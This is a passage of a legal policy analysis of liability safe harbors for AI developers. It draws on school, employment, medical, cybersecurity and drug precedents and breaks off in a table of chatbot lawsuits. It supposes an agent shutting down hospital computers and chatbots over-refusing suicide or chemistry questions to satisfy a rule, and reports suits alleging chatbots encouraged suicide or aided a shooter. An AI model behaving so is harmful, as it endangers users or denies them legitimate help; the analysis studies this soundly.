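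Frontier developers have a separate way to show that they meet the Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. They can sign a Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework. The Code is more specific, but it still needs explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Guidance like this lets officials clarify a list without formally changing it, although developers may have trouble telling a clarification from a new requirement.

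Whoever revises the list also has to decide what happens to developers that followed the old one. Suppose a developer follows every practice on an American state's list and releases an agent in March 2027. In September, experts agree that developers should also test what agents do with passwords they happen to find. The developer doesn't run the new test, and in November the agent shuts down a hospital's computers.

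| Who writes the list | Is the developer still protected in November? |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Almost certainly, because the statute will not have changed yet |
| Agency | Probably, unless the agency has acted unusually fast and given developers no time to adjust |
| NIST, with the version named in the statute | Yes, even if NIST has since added the test |
| NIST, with the statute adopting the latest version | Only until NIST adds the test |
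| Competing private bodies | Yes, while its certificate is in force, even if a stricter body already requires the test |

Under most of these arrangements, the hospital bears the loss even though experts already knew about the danger. Removing protection on the day the list changes would be unfair to the developer, which can't run a new test overnight. A legislature could instead give developers 60 days to run each new test on models that customers are still using. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its protection only for the danger the test addresses.

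The developer would then face an ordinary negligence claim, in which the hospital might use the new list against it. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts sometimes admit a later standard to show that a precaution was already feasible, even when the standard doesn't prove that the industry expected the precaution at the time. Deciding which list applies is harder for AI because developers change their models after release. A court can usually tell when a manufacturer sold a ladder, but an agent that its developer updates every few weeks has no single date for the court to use.

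## Whether parties pursue the safe harbor or its purpose

Even a sound, up-to-date list of practices fails if developers follow its wording without making their models safer. Critics call this box-ticking, and staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted it would happen under the first version of SB 813. AI safe harbors are too new to test that prediction, but schools, colleges and employers have faced similar incentives for decades.

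### Why people gather at the edge

Morse argued in 2016 that safe harbors and unsafe harbors give people different incentives. Suppose a statute treats a developer as careful if outside experts spend at least 200 hours attacking its model, and suppose each hour costs $10,000.

- A developer that planned 300 hours saves $1 million by stopping at 200, and the missing hours can't hurt it in court.
- A developer that planned 150 hours, and expected to pay $2 million in damages, spends another $500,000 to reach 200 hours and avoid the $2 million.
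- A developer that planned only 20 hours expected to pay just $1 million, because victims would struggle to trace the harm to it. Reaching 200 hours would cost $1.8 million, so it stays at 20.

Suppose instead that the statute deems a developer careless if the experts spend fewer than 50 hours. The developer that planned 20 hours has a good reason to buy 30 more. It may stop there, but a jury can still find that 50 hours was not enough. The other two developers have no reason to change their plans.

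| Hours planned under the vague standard | With a safe harbor at 200 hours | With an unsafe harbor below 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 300 |
| 150 | 200 | 150 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 |

With these numbers, the safe harbor leads the most careful developer to test less and doesn't change what the least careful one does. That may not matter if the last hundred hours of testing would have found nothing new. But a developer that buys testing for legal protection also has a reason to buy the cheapest hours that qualify.

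In Texas Law, Morse gives the example of a government that tells lobbyists it won't question them if they spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official. Morse expects them to spend exactly $10. In eight years as a tax lawyer, Morse also saw clients reshape merger deals to fit a safe harbor, even when the law didn't require it.

Some people might prefer to gamble. Horowitz, in *Copyright's Asymmetric Uncertainty*, cites psychological research suggesting that people take more risks when they face losses. An artist who wants to base a poster on a news photograph might therefore go ahead if the law is unclear, but stop if a clear rule of the same average strictness prohibited it. In the earlier example with lenient courts, a developer could pay 3 for tests and be safe, or do nothing and face a 35% chance of paying 10. Doing nothing costs more on average, but a developer that prefers to gamble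 with losses might choose it.

Horowitz's argument probably fits small developers better than large ones, whose lawyers and insurers are more likely to behave like Morse's clients. Horowitz still thinks the law should be clearer for copyright users, because people ought to know in advance what they can be punished for.

### The Texas special education target

Safe harbors can also hurt people who never had a chance to use them. Morse argued in 2025 that this is most likely when an intermediary applies the safe harbor to someone else, as employers do when they run job applicants through E-Verify. Intermediaries may apply it too rigidly because checking each case is expensive, they want to avoid risk, or they can shift the burden to people with little influence.

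Morse uses Texas schools as an example of avoiding risk. Federal law requires public schools to find and evaluate every child who may have a disability and need special education, and sets no limit on how many can qualify. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told districts that having no more than 8.5% of their students in special education would not raise an audit flag. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%.

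The national share fell much less, from about 14% in 2004 to 13.5% in 2014, according to Education Week (2018). In Texas, the number of students in special education dropped by 32,000 between the 2003–04 and 2016–17 school years, while total enrollment grew by more than a million (U.S. Department of Education, 2018). If the Texas share had stayed the same, about 150,000 more students would have been in special education in 2016–17.

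By 2016 the agency gave a district the best score, 0, if its share was 8.5% or less, 1 if it was no more than 11%, 2 if it was no more than 15%, and 3 if it was higher. The agency said that only a score of 3 could ever determine by itself how closely it intervened. A district at 10% should therefore have had little to fear from this measure alone, yet many districts aimed for 8.5%.

Federal officials visited twelve districts in February 2017 to find out how they had reduced the share of students in special education. The U.S. Department of Education's *Texas Part B 2017 Monitoring Visit Letter* describes a superintendent who "leans on the administrators" when the numbers are too high, because the school board "leans on him". His district's share fell from 12.5% in 2005 to 7.8% in 2016. In another district, the central office reviewed every request to refer a child for evaluation. The officials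 found no evidence in these districts that schools had been placing children in special education by mistake.

Many children got weaker help instead. Samuels (2016) reports that schools gave some of them plans under Section 504, a disability law that provides certain accommodations but fewer legal protections than special education. In some cases schools encouraged parents to take their children out of public school.

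The state replied that 8.5% had never been a cap. No rule forbade districts from exceeding it, which fits Morse's argument that a safe harbor can do harm without banning anything. But Texas is not a pure example, because for one district the target worked more like an unsafe harbor. That district had to write a corrective action plan in 2009–10 because more than 8.5% of its students were in special education, and it promised to reduce the number.

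For more than ten years, few people outside school administration knew about the target. Disability Rights Texas' *Denied No More* (2026) recounts how the group noticed the falling numbers, traced them to the target and took the story to the *Houston Chronicle*, which published its investigation in September 2016. Texas withdrew the target in 2017, and that May the legislature passed a law banning similar targets. The number of students in special education has since risen from 477,281 to 911,342, though ending the target may not explain the whole increase.

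The children who lost services did worse. *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education* (Ballis and Heath, 2021) compared districts that started far above the 8.5% target with districts that started closer to it, and students who spent more years under the target with students who spent fewer. It followed students who were already in special education in fifth grade. In an average district, the target made these students 3.7 percentage points more likely to lose special education, 2.0 points less likely to finish high school and 1.2 points less likely to enroll in college. The harm fell mainly on lower-income and minority students.

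The target was bad from the start, because a low share of children in special education does not show that a district is finding the ones who need it. A list of real AI safety practices would be less likely to push people in the wrong direction. But AI also has intermediaries, such as a hospital's purchasing office, which might refuse to buy any model without an audit. That would shut out a small developer that tests carefully but can't afford one. Under California's enacted SB 813, missing a standard does not in itself create liability. A clause like that would help the small developer in court, but it would not stop the hospital from refusing the model.

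Users could suffer as well. If a statute protected chatbot developers that "prevent harmful conversations about suicide", a cautious developer might have its chatbot end every conversation that mentioned suicide. The chatbot would then turn away grieving parents, nursing students and many people who needed help.

### College sports and the cost of a ratio

Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, requires colleges to treat women fairly in sports. In the 1990s the U.S. Department of Education said it would consider a sports program nondiscriminatory if the proportions of men and women among its athletes were close to those in the student body.

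Suppose a college has equal numbers of male and female students, but 300 male athletes and 200 female ones. It can reach the right proportions by adding 100 places for women or cutting 100 places for men. Cutting places is cheaper and satisfies the test, but gives no woman a new chance to play.

Colleges pursued both the safe harbor and its purpose. As Texas Law recounts, the test encouraged them to create opportunities for women, but some also shrank their men's teams. They tended to cut sports such as wrestling and gymnastics, which brought in no revenue and had few powerful supporters, while according to Morse, no college cut its football team.

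An AI safe harbor based on a ratio would have the same weakness. Suppose it protected developers that fixed at least 95% of the dangerous behaviors they found. If 80 of a model's 100 dangerous behaviors were easy to fix, its developer could qualify by fixing those and 15 others, or by searching less thoroughly and finding only the 80.

### Fewer cases for courts to learn from

If most developers qualify for a safe harbor, courts have fewer chances to decide what reasonable care requires. Suppose five developers each face four suits a year over hacking by their models, and one suit in twenty ends in a published decision about reasonable care. Courts produce one such decision a year. If four of the developers have a complete defense because they follow the listed safety practices, only the fifth developer's four suits a year can lead to such a decision, and courts produce one every five years.

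Those decisions would also be less useful, because the developer that stayed outside the safe harbor might be the least careful of the five. A court would then find only that doing almost no testing is careless, without considering whether the other four should have done more than the list required. Meanwhile, those four developers' practices would become the industry custom, which a jury might later treat as the normal level of care.

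Morse thinks safe harbors can help the law develop because they let lawmakers settle one question at a time. Limiting the protection to listed risks, or to a rebuttable presumption, would keep more of the other questions in court. But if developers had a complete defense for a listed risk, lawmakers would have to learn from incident reports and research what they might otherwise have learned from trials.

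### Box-ticking under a vague standard

Federal laws against employment discrimination did not require employers to adopt any particular policy or complaint procedure. Many employers adopted them anyway, and judges gradually came to treat them as proof that an employer had obeyed the law. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) documented this in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999.

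Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions and explain how the team coded them. Law students with at least 100 hours of training looked for 45 types of policies, offices and procedures. For each one, they recorded whether the judge mentioned it, whether the judge considered it relevant to the question of discrimination, and whether the judge took it as a sign that the employer had not discriminated without examining whether it was adequate. The researchers call this last step "judicial deference", and they counted three forms of it:

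- The judge never asked whether the policy worked. In a 1984 case, an appeals court held it against a dismissed employee that he had not used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless".
- The judge called the policy adequate despite strong evidence against it. In a 1988 case, a court accepted a rating system for choosing whom to lay off and dismissed examples of white employees whom the company had treated better than the plaintiff.
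- The judge admitted that the policy was flawed but relied on it anyway. In a 2000 case, an employee had to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the person she accused. The court still ruled for the employer and said that "any reasonable policy will do".

The researchers did not count a ruling as deference if the judge made even a minimal attempt to check whether the policy worked. In one such case, a company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against hiring relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and the woman won.

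In the federal trial courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it appeared in no opinions before 1980 but in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. These figures probably understate the problem because they leave out judges who looked at a policy only briefly.

Employees did much worse in cases where judges deferred to a policy. In the statistical model, an employee who otherwise had a 50% chance of winning at least something would have about a 25% chance if the judge accepted one policy without examining it, and about a 23% chance if the judge examined the policy and approved it. Judges accepted nearly twice as many policies without examining them as they approved after examining them.

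The opinions can't show whether deference caused the employers' victories. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the policy to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favorable to employees. It also appeared when employers asked the court to end a case before trial, a stage at which judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

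This evidence weakens the objection that box-ticking is a problem specific to safe harbors, since judges started accepting employers' paperwork without any statute telling them to. Courts could do the same for AI developers under ordinary negligence law. Edelman and colleagues found deference most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when judges had to rule on things they couldn't observe. Both conditions would apply to a family suing a large AI company over how carefully it had tested a model. A published safety framework and a clean audit might impress the court even if they hadn't made the model safer.

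But a vague standard gives the family more opportunity to challenge the framework than a complete defense does. In most of the opinions, judges did not defer, and when they examined a policy and found it inadequate, the employee was very likely to win something. A complete defense based on having a framework would prevent the court from considering whether the framework worked. The comparison is also imperfect because it relies on judges' written opinions, while juries decide many negligence cases and don't explain their verdicts.

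### Rewarding results

One remedy is to protect developers for achieving a result rather than for carrying out an activity. Krieger and colleagues cite research on employers that supports this. Agreements that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and that the government held employers to, increased their numbers in management. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs had little effect on those numbers.

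The Texas target was also a measurable result, and it did serious harm, but another target in the same monitoring system had better effects. Under it, districts were supposed to keep the share of Black students in special education no more than one percentage point above their share of all students. Brookings' *Special education* reports that Black special education students in districts under pressure to meet this target became 2% more likely to finish high school and 4.6% more likely to enroll in college. A similar target for Hispanic students had no such effect.

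Losing special education hurt some students and helped others. Brookings suggests this is because the target for Black students affected more children whom schools had wrongly placed in special education, while the 8.5% target took help away from children who needed it. It warns against concluding that caps are the best solution and recommends evaluating each child better. How well a numerical target works therefore depends on how closely the number is tied to the law's purpose.

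For AI, a statute could require that outside experts fail to get past a model's safeguards in 200 hours, rather than only that they spend 200 hours trying. If the state chose the experts, a developer couldn't pass by hiring weak ones. It could still pass by making the model refuse harmless questions about chemistry or computer security, so the test should also measure how often the model refuses legitimate requests. Like other ways of measuring safeguards, this works better for common injuries than for rare catastrophes.

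### Random audits

Texas districts reduced their numbers because a high share could attract an audit. If the state had chosen districts by lottery, turning away a child would not have changed a district's chance of being audited. This is a good argument for random audits, but Texas never tried them, so it provides no direct evidence that they would have worked.

An audit deters box-ticking only if the expected penalty is larger than the savings. Let p be the chance that an audit catches a developer, L what the developer loses if caught, and s what it saves by doing a practice badly. The developer has a financial reason to do the practice properly if

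p × L > s.

If a developer saves $2 million by running weak tests and has a 10% chance of getting caught, getting caught must cost it more than $20 million to deter it. Losing a safe harbor might cost it that much if it expected large lawsuits, but probably not if victims would have trouble suing it anyway.

Auditors also have to examine the right evidence. Federal officials reviewed the Texas monitoring system, including its special education measures, in 2006 and 2011, but the target remained in place after both reviews. They found the problem in 2017, when they read districts' internal plans and interviewed teachers and administrators.

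There are so few frontier developers that a state could audit all of them every year, as Illinois's SB 315 will require. The auditors could pick several past releases at random, repeat some of the tests and compare the results with what the developer reported. The developer would then have to test every model properly, because it wouldn't know which ones the auditors would choose.

### Losing protection for a practice that doesn't work

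A legislature could also let victims defeat the safe harbor by proving that a listed practice was ineffective. The employment cases offer some support for this, since employees did much better when judges examined a policy and found it inadequate. But letting victims raise the issue isn't enough. In the 2000 harassment case, the employee pointed out exactly what was wrong with the complaint procedure, and the court accepted it anyway. Krieger and colleagues urge judges to examine policies carefully before drawing conclusions from them. A statute could require courts to make a finding on whether the practice worked before granting protection.

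The statute would have to define "ineffective" carefully. Suppose a safeguard stops 90 out of 100 attempts to misuse a model, and one of the other ten injures someone. The safeguard was still worth having. If one failure removed protection, the safe harbor would disappear whenever someone needed to sue. The court should instead ask how well the safeguard worked across all the attempts, using what the developer knew or could have measured when it released the model.

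Deciding this question would require some of the expert testimony that safe harbors are supposed to avoid. A legislature could limit the expense by making the developer produce the evidence. To claim protection, the developer would have to show that, before release, the safeguard stopped, say, at least 80% of the attacks in a test conducted by outsiders. A developer without such results would have to defend the case under ordinary negligence law.

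## Whether liability protection has improved safety in medicine, cybersecurity and drugs

American states have protected doctors, businesses that hold personal data and drug makers from injury suits if they followed safety practices. The Texas special education target and the employment cases show how people respond to official targets and paperwork, but neither involved a law of this kind.

### Maine's practice guidelines

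In 1990 Maine's legislature tried to reduce defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It invited doctors in obstetrics and gynecology, anesthesiology, radiology and emergency medicine to join a demonstration project. Committees made up mostly of doctors chose about twenty guidelines, largely from national medical associations, and the state licensing board adopted them as regulations. From January 1992, a participating doctor who had followed a relevant guideline had an affirmative defense to a malpractice claim. A patient could use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence of carelessness only if the doctor had raised the guideline first.

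One guideline covered when doctors could skip a neck x-ray for people who arrive at an emergency room strapped to a board after a car crash. Doctors x-rayed nearly all of these patients, although a conscious patient with no neck pain and no sign of nerve damage almost never has a neck fracture. This is close to an ideal subject for a safe harbor because the situation is common and well studied, and anyone can check the patient's chart afterwards.

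Hardly any doctors used the defense. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that five years into the project, insurers had reported one claim in which a participating doctor invoked a guideline. By the time the project expired around 2000, no doctor had used the defense in court. Both counts may be right, since doctors could also raise the defense before a panel that screened claims ahead of trial.

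One reason was that the guidelines applied to only an estimated 3% to 4% of medical practice in the state. Another was that lawyers and insurers, not doctors, decide how to defend a malpractice suit. Maine's defense lawyers doubted that a guideline could be general enough for a whole profession to accept and specific enough to settle a particular case. They also thought jurors might dislike a doctor who seemed to work from a checklist. A lawyer with a good conventional defense had little reason to test a new statute.

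AI developers would probably be more willing to invoke a safe harbor in court. A developer facing a suit for hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to test the statute, and it would benefit from the precedent in later suits. But the worry about jurors still applies, especially if the developer's engineers knew about a danger that the listed practices didn't cover.

A defense could change how doctors work even if nobody uses it in court, so federal evaluators compared obstetrics in Maine with earlier practice there and with practice in Vermont and New Hampshire. Mello and Kachalia report that participating doctors performed fewer cesarean sections during the project, but the rate fell at least as much in the comparison groups. Doctors in all the groups got better at following guidelines on fetal distress, and participants improved significantly more. Participants also documented their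 compliance more often, which may reflect better care or just better paperwork. The evaluators did not examine whether mothers or babies were healthier.

Only one in five doctors said the project had led them to change their practice, and many said they already followed the guidelines. Just 38% thought the project had reduced their risk of a malpractice suit.

*Clinical Practice Guidelines as Legal Standards*, from the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that defends the right to sue, quotes the Maine Bureau of Insurance as finding that the state's guidelines project had "no measurable effect" on claims, settlement costs or premiums. The project could still have had an effect that went undetected. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) had reported that federal auditors lacked the data to tell whether the guidelines had reduced defensive medicine, partly because the state's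 major insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems. The project was also too small for anyone to detect a moderate change in claims. If 400 doctors each faced one claim every ten years, and the guidelines covered 4% of those claims, fewer than two claims a year would involve a guideline.

Other states did no better. A similar project in Florida, which ended in 1998, attracted only 20% of eligible obstetricians. Minnesota passed a law in 1992 that let approved guidelines serve as an absolute defense, but did not renew it. Mello, Kachalia and Studdert concluded in *Medical Liability* (2017) that the state programs "have withered".

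### Replaying malpractice claims in Oregon

Because so few doctors had used a safe harbor, *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia et al., 2014) examined how one would have affected past malpractice claims. The study used closed Oregon claims from 2002 to 2009. For each claim, reviewers considered whether a published guideline applied and whether following it would have prevented the injury.

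Accounts of the results give different percentages because they use different totals. The paper's abstract reports on 266 claims, while AHRQ's *Carilion Medical Center*, a set of grant summaries from the federal agency that funded the research, says 907 were examined. The 266 appear to be the claims that doctors reviewed more closely. The table shows the counts against both totals. The last three counts come from Ubel's *Are safe harbors the answer to fixing medical malpractice?* (2014). The number of departures from guidelines is derived from Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, which reports that doctors could have avoided the injury in 63.1% of the cases where they departed from a guideline.

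| What reviewers found | Claims | Share of 907 | Share of 266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guideline applied | 133 | 15% | 50% |
| The doctor departed from it | About 65 | 7% | 24% |
| Following it would have prevented the injury | 41 | 4.5% | 15% |
| A safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor | 3 | 0.3% | 1% |
| The result might have changed in the patient's favor if departures counted against doctors | 14 | 1.5% | 5% |

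Doctors had followed the guideline in roughly 68 of the 133 claims, but a safe harbor would have changed the outcome in their favor in only 3. Mello and Kachalia explain that doctors who followed an applicable guideline usually won anyway. Courts already let experts discuss guidelines, so doctors could use their compliance as evidence and get most of the protection that a safe harbor would have given them. A safe harbor would have helped defendants mainly by resolving claims faster, which it would have done in 9.5% of them, according to AHRQ's summary.

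The possible safety benefit is larger but less certain. Following the guidelines would have prevented the 41 injuries, but the study could not show whether legal protection would have made doctors follow them. In a survey of more than 2,000 Oregon providers, 82% of respondents agreed that a safe harbor would increase their adherence. Maine's experience suggests discounting that figure heavily. If a safe harbor had changed the doctor's conduct in one in five of the 41 cases, it would have prevented about eight injuries, while three patients would have lost compensation. That would still be a good result for patients as a group, provided the guidelines were sound.

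The last row of the table suggests a different design, in which patients could also use the guideline to show that a doctor was careless. A safe harbor alone only withholds a benefit from doctors who ignore the guideline. Letting patients use it too would give doctors another reason to follow it, and more patients than doctors would have gained from the change in Oregon. AI bills could likewise let both developers and the people suing them use the list of safety practices, though a developer with a good reason for departing from the list would need a chance to explain it.

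Guidelines covered few malpractice claims, even though medicine has nearly 3,000 of them from more than 350 organizations, according to a count cited in *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025). AI has far fewer established practices, so a safe harbor limited to specific, listed risks might also decide few lawsuits. The first version of California's SB 813 would have decided more lawsuits only because it had no such limit.

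Doctors' organizations can also write guidelines with lawsuits in mind. Stewart and Peck describe a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court found that two pathology organizations had written guidelines "to limit how the courts can find" their members liable. The guidelines described how experts should review a slide before accusing a laboratory of misreading it. The court refused to bar the patient's expert from testifying on the basis of those guidelines.

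Stewart and Peck mainly criticize a new provision in the American Law Institute's summary of malpractice law. It would allow a jury to find that a doctor met an acceptable standard of care because the doctor followed "a relevant and authoritative practice guideline". Patients would get no equivalent benefit when a doctor departed from such a guideline. Both took part in the Institute's project but oppose the provision, partly because they think it lets the profession set its own standard. The objection would be stronger in AI, where a few developers could write most of an industry guideline.

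### State cybersecurity laws

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is closer to the AI bills because it protects companies instead of individual professionals. A business qualifies if it creates, maintains and complies with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework (Justia, *2023 Ohio Revised Code*, 2023). If hackers steal people's personal information, the business has an affirmative defense to tort claims that its poor security caused the breach. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

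Suppose hackers steal 50,000 patients' records from a clinic that followed NIST's framework, and the patients sue for negligence and for breach of a promise in the clinic's privacy policy. Ohio's safe harbor can defeat the negligence claim but not the contract claim. *Ohio Enacts Unique Safe Harbor to Reduce Data Breach Litigation Risks* points out that the defense does not apply to contracts or statutory violations. To use it, the clinic must prove that its program reasonably conformed to the framework. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that this may be difficult because NIST has no standard certification process. Both sides might hire experts to argue about whether the clinic's program was good enough, which is much the same argument they would have without the statute.

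Other states have copied the idea with different amounts of protection.

| Law | Protection for a business that qualifies | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Affirmative defense to tort claims over a breach | Contract and statutory claims survive |
| Utah, 2021 | Separate affirmative defenses for security, for the response to a breach and for notifying victims | No protection if the business knew of the threat and failed to act in time |
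| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | No protection for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages | Only businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

Texas also adjusts its requirements to a company's size. The smallest businesses need little more than password rules and staff training, while those with at least 100 employees must follow a full framework. Oklahoma's 2023 law covers only hospitals, and Iowa and Tennessee passed their own versions the same year, according to Locke Lord (2023).

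The spread of these laws shows that legislators like the model, but not that it prevents breaches. According to Quinn Emanuel, Ohio's legislature expected fewer lawsuits and faster rulings, but the number of reported cases can't show whether it was right. Courts would publish few decisions about the defense if it worked perfectly, because victims' lawyers would stop suing businesses that qualified, but also if businesses ignored the law. Many data breach suits settle anyway, and a business may use the defense to negotiate a lower settlement that never becomes public.

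A better test would compare breaches at similar businesses in Ohio and neighboring states before and after 2018. The results would still be hard to interpret. Many companies operate in several states, and a business might adopt NIST's framework because an insurer or a large customer requires it. Companies with better security also detect more breaches, which could make their record look worse. Researchers might learn more by checking which businesses changed their security after the law passed and then having outside testers try to break into their systems.

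Legislators could still copy Utah's exception for known threats into an AI safe harbor, so that a developer would lose its protection if it ignored a specific warning. Like other exceptions that depend on what a company knew, this one would work better alongside a duty to look for threats.

### Michigan's shield for approved drugs

Michigan went much further for drug makers. A 1995 law shielded them from liability for injuries from any drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved as safe and effective, as long as the drug and its label matched the approval. A maker lost this protection if it bribed an official, deliberately withheld required information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval, or sold the drug after the FDA had ordered it off the market. A maker that was merely slow to respond to signs of danger kept its protection. Makers of other products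 got only a rebuttable presumption, and only if the government had approved or set standards for the aspect of the product that caused the injury.

FDA approval is a much more demanding test than any AI bill's list of practices, because a drug's maker has to submit evidence from trials on people. Trials can still miss a rare danger. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients and its maker tests it on 3,000. The chance that the trials produce no cases is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. If two million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will have liver failure. A developer that tests a chatbot in 3,000 conversations has the same problem when customers start millions of them.

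The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among long-term users. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, but Michigan's law barred ordinary product liability claims over the drug because the FDA had approved it. In 2011 the state's Court of Appeals held that the law even blocked the attorney general from recovering what the state's Medicaid program had spent on Vioxx.

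Federal law could also block patients who believed that a company had deceived the FDA. The plaintiff in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004) had needed a liver transplant after taking the painkiller Duract. A federal appeals court held that federal law displaced Michigan's exception for withheld information unless the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split 4 to 4 in 2008, leaving the conflict unresolved. Patients in Michigan's federal courts therefore still needed the FDA to find that it had been deceived. A state AI law that removed protection from developers who lied to a federal evaluator might run into the same problem, which the state could avoid by using its own evaluator.

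Michigan's Supreme Court had upheld the shield in 2003, in a case about the diet drug combination fen-phen. The patients argued that the legislature had unlawfully handed its power to a federal agency. The court replied that the FDA makes its approval decisions for its own reasons and that a state may attach legal consequences to them. This reasoning could help a state that ties an AI safe harbor to federal testing, though courts elsewhere might not accept it.

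Most states treated FDA approval differently from Michigan. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not bar a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. The court noted that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially once new risks emerge after approval, and that lawsuits can uncover dangers and give companies a reason to disclose them. Michigan's shield removed that incentive for injuries in the state. The legislature repealed the shield in 2023, effective early 2024.

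Michigan's shield was unlikely to make drugs more dangerous, because the state has about 3% of the American population and companies sell the same drugs with the same labels across the country. A maker that expected $100 million in damages nationwide would have saved roughly $3 million from Michigan's law, too little to change how it tested a drug. The law did clearly change who paid for injuries. An AI safe harbor in a single small state would probably also do little to change developers' precautions, because they usually release the same model everywhere, but people injured in that state could lose their claims.

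### How AI differs

The three precedents differ from frontier AI in ways that affect how much they can teach.

| | Medicine | Cybersecurity | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the practices | Decades | NIST's framework dates from 2014 | Federal safety review since 1938 | A few years |
| Harm from one failure | Usually one patient | Stolen data from up to millions of people | Sometimes thousands of patients | Possibly thousands of deaths |
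| Who could get protection | Several hundred doctors in Maine | Almost any business in Ohio | Makers of approved drugs | A handful of developers |
| Expert review beforehand | State board adopted the guidelines | None required | FDA approves each drug | No agency has to approve each model |

Maine and Oregon offer the most encouraging evidence on safety, but they relied on guidelines that doctors had tested over many years, and even those applied to few disputes. AI safety practices are newer. A medical guideline that is wrong about fetal distress can harm patients one at a time, which gives doctors a chance to notice and correct the error. Developers might not get that chance if their guidelines are wrong about how to contain a dangerous model. The Vioxx case is a better guide to that risk because one mistaken judgment affected a very large number of people.

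AI developers are easier to inspect than Ohio's businesses because there are few of them, but their small number would also make the safe harbor's results hard to judge. Maine's program had several hundred doctors and still produced too few claims to measure its effect, so catastrophes at five AI companies would provide even less data.

The lack of an expert regulator for AI is the hardest difference to fix through drafting. The FDA examines a drug before sale, collects reports of injuries afterwards and can withdraw approval, yet Michigan's liability shield still protected makers of drugs that turned out to be dangerous. An AI statute that relied on published documents would give the same protection without any of those checks.

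A legislature without such a regulator could at least borrow Utah's exception for known threats. In 2000, four years before Merck withdrew Vioxx, a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. To decide whether Merck kept its protection under an exception like Utah's, a court would have had to determine whether the trial had put the company on notice of a danger and whether it had responded in time.

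## Whether courts can decide the hard cases

A safe harbor limited to foreseeable dangers leaves courts the disputes that its drafters found too difficult or never thought of, so it works only if courts can decide them reasonably well. A court judging how Merck responded to the Vioxx trial could have drawn on decades of drug cases, but judges have very little AI case law.

### AI cases up to December 2026

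Megan Garcia's suit has produced the fullest ruling so far. Garcia alleged that 14-year-old Sewell Setzer became addicted to a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character, and that its replies encouraged his suicide. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the suit, but in May 2025 Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

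On whether the companies owed a duty of care, the judge reasoned that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. The judge treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge also accepted, for the time being, that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which was the closest the ruling came to deciding causation.

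In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thinks design cannot be separated from expression, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. Goldman also points out that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google had fixed since deciding in 2021 not to launch an early version of the chatbot. That evidence might have changed the result later in the case. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Google and Character.AI settled this suit and several others in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, and that the court filings contain no admission of liability.

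The best-known case against OpenAI has not got that far. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his suicide coach. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The dispute is about causation, which a jury could find hard to decide even with the full chat history.

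In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine's case with about a dozen others so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). OpenAI describes ChatGPT in these cases as a "software based service", and whether it is a product was still an open question in May, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

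Two federal suits concern violence against other people. In one, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. In the other, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

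| Case | Duty | Product or service | Causation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Adequately alleged | Product, for design defects | Adequately alleged | Settled January 2026 |
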